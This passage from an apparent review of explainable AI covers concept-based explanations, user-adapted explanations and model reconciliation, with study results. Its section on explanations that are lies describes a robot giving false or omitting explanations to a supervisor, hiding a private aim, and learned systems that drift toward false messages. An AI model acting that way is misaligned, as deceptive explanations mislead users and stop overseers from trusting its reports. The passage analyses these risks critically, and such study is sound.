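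In one case the network misclassified basketball as volleyball, and an ordinary heat map did not make clear why. FaCT showed that patterns for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to the scores for both sports. A developer could learn from this that the network confuses the two sports because they share these features.

The patterns are ones the network learned, though, and have no names. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues picked the best of a labelling program's top three suggestions, the pattern for limbs was named "flexible" and the one for people in shirts "rugby". They also asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable each pattern was from ten example pictures. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised the ratings of patterns in early layers by about half a point out of 5. But the published comparison covers patterns that had scored 2.5 or less without highlights. Some of those low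 scores were probably due to chance, so a second group of raters would have given higher ones even without highlights.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, start from words instead. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A second program finds the attributes in photographs, and the researchers keep those that appear often enough. For each attribute, software computes a concept vector, here the difference between the layer's average activity for 100 patches that show the attribute and for 100 that don't. It uses this vector to locate the attribute in a new photograph and multiplies the result by LRP relevance. A region is therefore bright only if the network detects the attribute there and the region also counted towards the class. Finally, each attribute gets the weight

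w = (p(x) − p(x with the attribute blanked out)) / p(x),

where p is the probability of the class. If blanking out the beak lowers "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.2, the beak's weight is 0.75.

In a study with 58 people, participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose which of five concepts it matched. They were right 72 per cent of the time with ConEx, compared with 58 and 34 per cent for two earlier concept-based methods and 20 per cent by chance. The study didn't test whether participants could predict the network's behaviour, and no group saw ordinary heat maps.

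Elisha and colleagues suggest that human concepts may help keep incidental background details out of an explanation. This could be a serious disadvantage when the classifier relies on those details. If it recognises horses by a copyright tag and the list of attributes contains only manes and hooves, the map will probably leave out the tag. The map would then look more sensible than an ordinary heat map but be less useful for finding the fault.

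A shared vocabulary can settle some disagreements without any information about the user. Ann and Ben, the two birdwatchers, could test the concept "white eyebrow" on many photographs of wrens to find out whether their app uses it. They would get the same score, but only one of them would learn something new. ConEx has 3,602 concepts for ImageNet, and the vocabulary doesn't indicate which few a particular user is wrong about.

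### Why not my plan?

A user's question can reveal some of what they believe. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that answers users who propose an alternative to a program's plan. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the program plans to jump over a skull on its way to a key, and the user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The program can simulate the user's plan and find that it fails. But its record of the game is a list of 256 bytes from the computer's memory, which would mean nothing to the user.

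The system therefore builds a small symbolic model out of the user's own concepts, such as "skull on the left" or "on a ladder". For each concept, it trains a classifier on examples to detect whether the concept is present. It then looks for the condition that the failed action was missing:

1. It lists every concept that was absent when the action failed.
2. It simulates many similar situations.
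3. Whenever the action succeeds without one of the listed concepts, it crosses that concept off.

Suppose "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key" were all false when walking left failed. In one simulation, a player who isn't on a ladder and has no key walks left successfully, which rules out those two conditions. The system then tells the user that walking left requires "no skull on the left". If the user's plan would work but cost more than the program's, a similar search produces a statement such as "attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500", when the program's whole plan costs 20.

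The system also computes a confidence level for its explanations. Suppose a concept is present in a fraction q of all situations, and the system starts with a probability of 1/2 that the concept is a required condition. After one success with the concept present, that probability rises to 1/(1 + q). This is 0.91 for a rare concept with q = 0.1 but 0.53 for a common one with q = 0.9, because a common concept would probably have been present anyway. In one of the Montezuma tests, the correct explanation involved a very common concept and ended with a probability of 0.51, even though the search had eliminated every alternative.

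If the user never mentioned skulls, the search will normally eliminate every concept on the list, which indicates that the vocabulary is insufficient. The system can then ask for more concepts, perhaps using a heat map as a prompt, and test whether a new one explains the failure. Kambhampati and colleagues call this vocabulary reconciliation. It may also involve teaching the user a new concept when a system relies on something people have no word for.

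The signal is not completely reliable, because the simulations might fail to rule out a concept that only tends to accompany the real condition. The system would then offer that concept as the explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from the user's own concepts can easily reinforce the user's confirmation bias, and they use the confidence score to screen out weak explanations.

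One study compared concept-based explanations with heat maps in a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In this version, the player first had to turn on a switch. Whenever participants tried to push the box too early, the game restarted and they saw an explanation. The 23 people who got concept-based explanations finished in 44 seconds on average, while the 25 who got heat maps took 134 seconds. Every heat map highlighted the switch, but participants still had to work out what it was for.

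This is good evidence that naming a condition can be much more useful than marking its location. But the comparison was rather uneven, because one group read the rule they had broken while the other saw which parts of the screen an AI player would focus on. The test also measured how well people learned the game, not whether they could predict the program.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe their method as model reconciliation (changing the user's mental model until the decision makes sense) for the special case where the user's model is empty. The method therefore gives the same answer to everyone who proposes the same alternative plan with the same vocabulary, whatever mistake led them to it.

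### Choosing an explanation by its predicted effect

Bayesian teaching treats an explanation as a lesson. The system has a model of a learner, and prefers whatever would lead that learner to the right conclusion. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, write the rule as

P(D) ∝ f_L(y | x, D),

where x is a photograph, y is the label the network gave it, and D is a possible explanation, here a small set of training pictures. The right-hand side is the probability that the modelled learner L would predict y after seeing D. If there are three possible sets, and the learner would predict the network's label with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, the system chooses them with probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

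In one example, the network labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". The system picks two pictures of barns and two of flagpoles that should make a learner expect "flagpole". The learner is a second neural network, almost identical to the one being explained. Yang and colleagues justify this by noting that such networks match human labels fairly well.

Yang and colleagues show that when the same rule chooses pixels instead of pictures, it is equivalent to RISE, the heat-map method that uses random masks. So one standard heat-map method contains a model of its reader, but that model is a neural network and is the same for everyone.

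In one experiment, people predicted which of two labels the network had given to each of about 150 photographs. By design, the network was wrong on two-thirds of them.

| | No explanation (76 people) | Examples and heat maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Network was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Network was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

If the effects in the last two rows stayed the same for a network that was right 90 per cent of the time, the explanations would lower people's accuracy by about 4.6 points.

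Most of the gain also seems to have come from the heat maps. Across the whole study of 631 participants and 15 combinations of explanations, heat maps helped people predict the network's mistakes. The selected examples did not clearly help with this, although they helped more than random examples when the network was right.

The study also tested whether the learner model could predict which examples would help people and which would mislead them. It could when the network had labelled the photograph correctly, but when the network was wrong, the learner model's predictions had no relation to how well people did. This is a significant weakness because people generally expected the network to be right, so their expectations most needed correcting on the photographs it got wrong.

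### Learning what puzzles people

A model of the user can also come from data about users. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, point out that people usually can't write down their mental model of a robot, and that a program that infers one may represent it in terms the user doesn't share. They therefore train a program to predict only whether a person will find a given step puzzling after hearing certain facts.

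In their example, a warehouse robot with a full battery makes a detour to its docking station. A new employee thinks that robots go there only to recharge. In fact, this robot is carrying a fragile box, and fragile boxes need an inspection at the station. Let L(s, M) be 1 if the program predicts that step s will make sense to the user after the messages M, and 0 otherwise. The robot then picks the messages that minimise

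cost(M) + α · Σ (1 − L(s, M)),

where the sum runs over the steps of its route and α is the penalty for each puzzling step. Suppose each message costs 1 and α is 3. Saying nothing leaves one puzzling step and costs 3. Mentioning both the fragile box and the inspection rule costs 2. But the trained program predicted that the inspection rule alone would be enough, which costs 1, because people would work out for themselves that the box must be fragile. A search that ignored people's ability to fill in gaps would have included both facts.

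The program was a decision tree trained on 38 people's judgements of the robot's routes. It scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests a program on answers left out of its training. That score is high, but many steps of a route are unremarkable, so always predicting "not puzzling" might also score well. Sreedharan and colleagues did not test the chosen messages on new people.

They also made the participants more alike than real users would be. Everyone read the same facts about the robot and took a test on them, and the researchers dropped seven of the original 45 people for finding nothing puzzling in the first route, which was shown without an explanation. The program therefore models a typical new employee. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting users into several types and training a program for each, but the system would still have to identify each new user's type.

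### A dialogue that tracks beliefs

In *CX-ToM*, Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed a system that explains an image classifier over several turns of dialogue and updates its estimate of the user's understanding after each turn. Each explanation gives the smallest set of concepts one could add to or remove from the image to change the classifier's answer. To change "goat" to "sheep", for instance, one would add wool and remove the beard and horns.

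The system uses its estimate of the user's beliefs to choose which alternative to discuss. Suppose the network labels a photograph "woman", and the other possible labels are "man" and "deer". If the user trusts the network to recognise people but doubts that it can tell women from men, the system explains why the answer wasn't "man". If the user doubts that it can recognise people at all, the system explains why the answer wasn't "deer". This is the clearest example here of an explanation that depends on the user's mental model, because the photograph and the network are the same in both cases. It also addresses a problem with contrastive heat maps, which need someone to supply the foil, the label to compare against.

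Akula and colleagues measure success by "justified trust". Suppose a network is right on six of ten pictures, and a user expects it to be right on five of those six. The user's justified positive trust is 5/6, or 83 per cent. If the user expects failure on only one of the four pictures the network gets wrong, their justified negative trust is 25 per cent. Someone who trusts everything would score 100 per cent for positive trust and 0 per cent for negative trust. These measures are useful because they separate understanding from confidence. They require less than forward simulation, because the user doesn't have to predict which wrong label the network will give.

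Akula and colleagues report that CX-ToM did significantly better than heat maps on trust and on satisfaction with the explanations. Unlike a heat map, though, CX-ToM uses concepts, contrasts and conversation as well as an estimate of the user's beliefs, so this result doesn't by itself show that the estimate helped.

A language model could now hold such a conversation in ordinary language and guess the user's beliefs from their questions. It would still need reliable information about the network, because an explanation can suit the user and still misdescribe what drove the output.

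### When the user model is wrong

An adapted explanation, unlike a fixed one, can fail because it is based on a wrong assumption about what the user knows. Suppose the warehouse robot goes to its station to recharge, and its explanation is based on the assumption that the employee doesn't know what the station is for. It explains that robots recharge there. The employee already knows this but wrongly believes the battery is full, so the explanation is true but leaves them as puzzled as before. A full list of facts would have included the battery level.

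Such errors are hard to notice because users don't see what the system left out. They may also be most common for users with unusual beliefs. A system trained on typical users will tend to correct typical mistakes, so an expert or a complete beginner may get an explanation intended for someone else.

### Explanations that are lies

If a system chooses explanations by their effect on the user, a false explanation may work better than a true one. Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, analyse how this could happen in model reconciliation. Their example is a robot that has to photograph a swimming pool inside a building. It takes a roundabout route through the pump room, and its supervisor, Dave, asks why it doesn't go straight from the engine room to the pool. Each of the following answers would make the robot's route the best one on Dave's map.

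| Robot's answer | Changes to Dave's map | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubble blocks the way in two places | 2 | Yes |
| There is no door between the engine room and the pool | 1 | No |
| Rubble blocks that door | 1 | No |
| A monster is in that area | 1 | No |

The second answer is what Chakraborti and Kambhampati call a lie of omission, in which the robot denies something in its own model. The last two are lies of commission, which add something that isn't in the model. All three lies are shorter than the truth, so a program that looked only for the shortest successful explanation would choose one of them.

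In ordinary reconciliation, the rule that corrections must be true prevents this. The rule also keeps the search small. Four differences between the maps allow only 16 sets of corrections, while a robot that may assert or deny any of 20 statements has more than a million to choose from. However, a robot can lie by omission without making anything up, and such lies are fairly easy to compute, so the difficulty of lying offers limited protection against deception.

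Without the rule, the robot's decision doesn't have to be good. A program could start from any plan and search for beliefs that would make that plan look best. Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe this as persuasion, and it needs no information about what is true. A robot can also mislead people without explaining anything. If its real aim is to relax by the pool, it can take the route Dave expects, and he won't think to ask why.

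Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that outright lies of this kind don't happen by accident, because someone has to program them. That seems right for a planner with a built-in rule that its messages must be true, but it is less reassuring for a system that learns which messages satisfy people. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their learned user model requires the messages to be true, and they call the resemblance between useful explanations and lies troubling. The messages in their study were true because the researchers wrote them. If a language model wrote the messages and the system kept whichever ones stopped users from asking questions, false messages could become common without anyone intending it.

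A lie might sometimes help the user or the team. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare such lies with those doctors tell patients for the patients' own good. Doctors now do this less than they once did, partly because it erodes trust. When a treatment that involved deception failed, the verdict almost always went against the doctor, because the patient hadn't properly consented. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either avoid deception or get users' consent to it in advance. They expect that giving this consent would affect how people treat the system afterwards.

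### The case for evidence that stays the same

These risks are a reason to keep heat maps, at least alongside adapted explanations. Two auditors who apply the same method and settings to the same network and photograph should get the same map, apart from differences caused by random sampling, so they can check each other's work. To check an adapted explanation, they would also need a record of what the system assumed about the user.

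Because methods disagree, a company could mislead people by trying several methods and baselines and publishing the heat map that looks best. The map would count as independent evidence only if an auditor fixed the method and baseline in advance. Even then, it would be hard to interpret for a patient or a loan applicant, who can't be expected to know what a baseline is.

A reasonable compromise would be to let the user's beliefs determine which facts an explanation includes, but not how it describes them. For example, if an image classifier's explanation system predicts that a user will overlook the background, it might point out that snow there affected the classification. It would also show the unadapted heat map and the result of editing out the snow, so that the user could check the claim. This would prevent the system from inventing facts, but it could still include only those that make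 the decision look good, and the user would have no way to tell.
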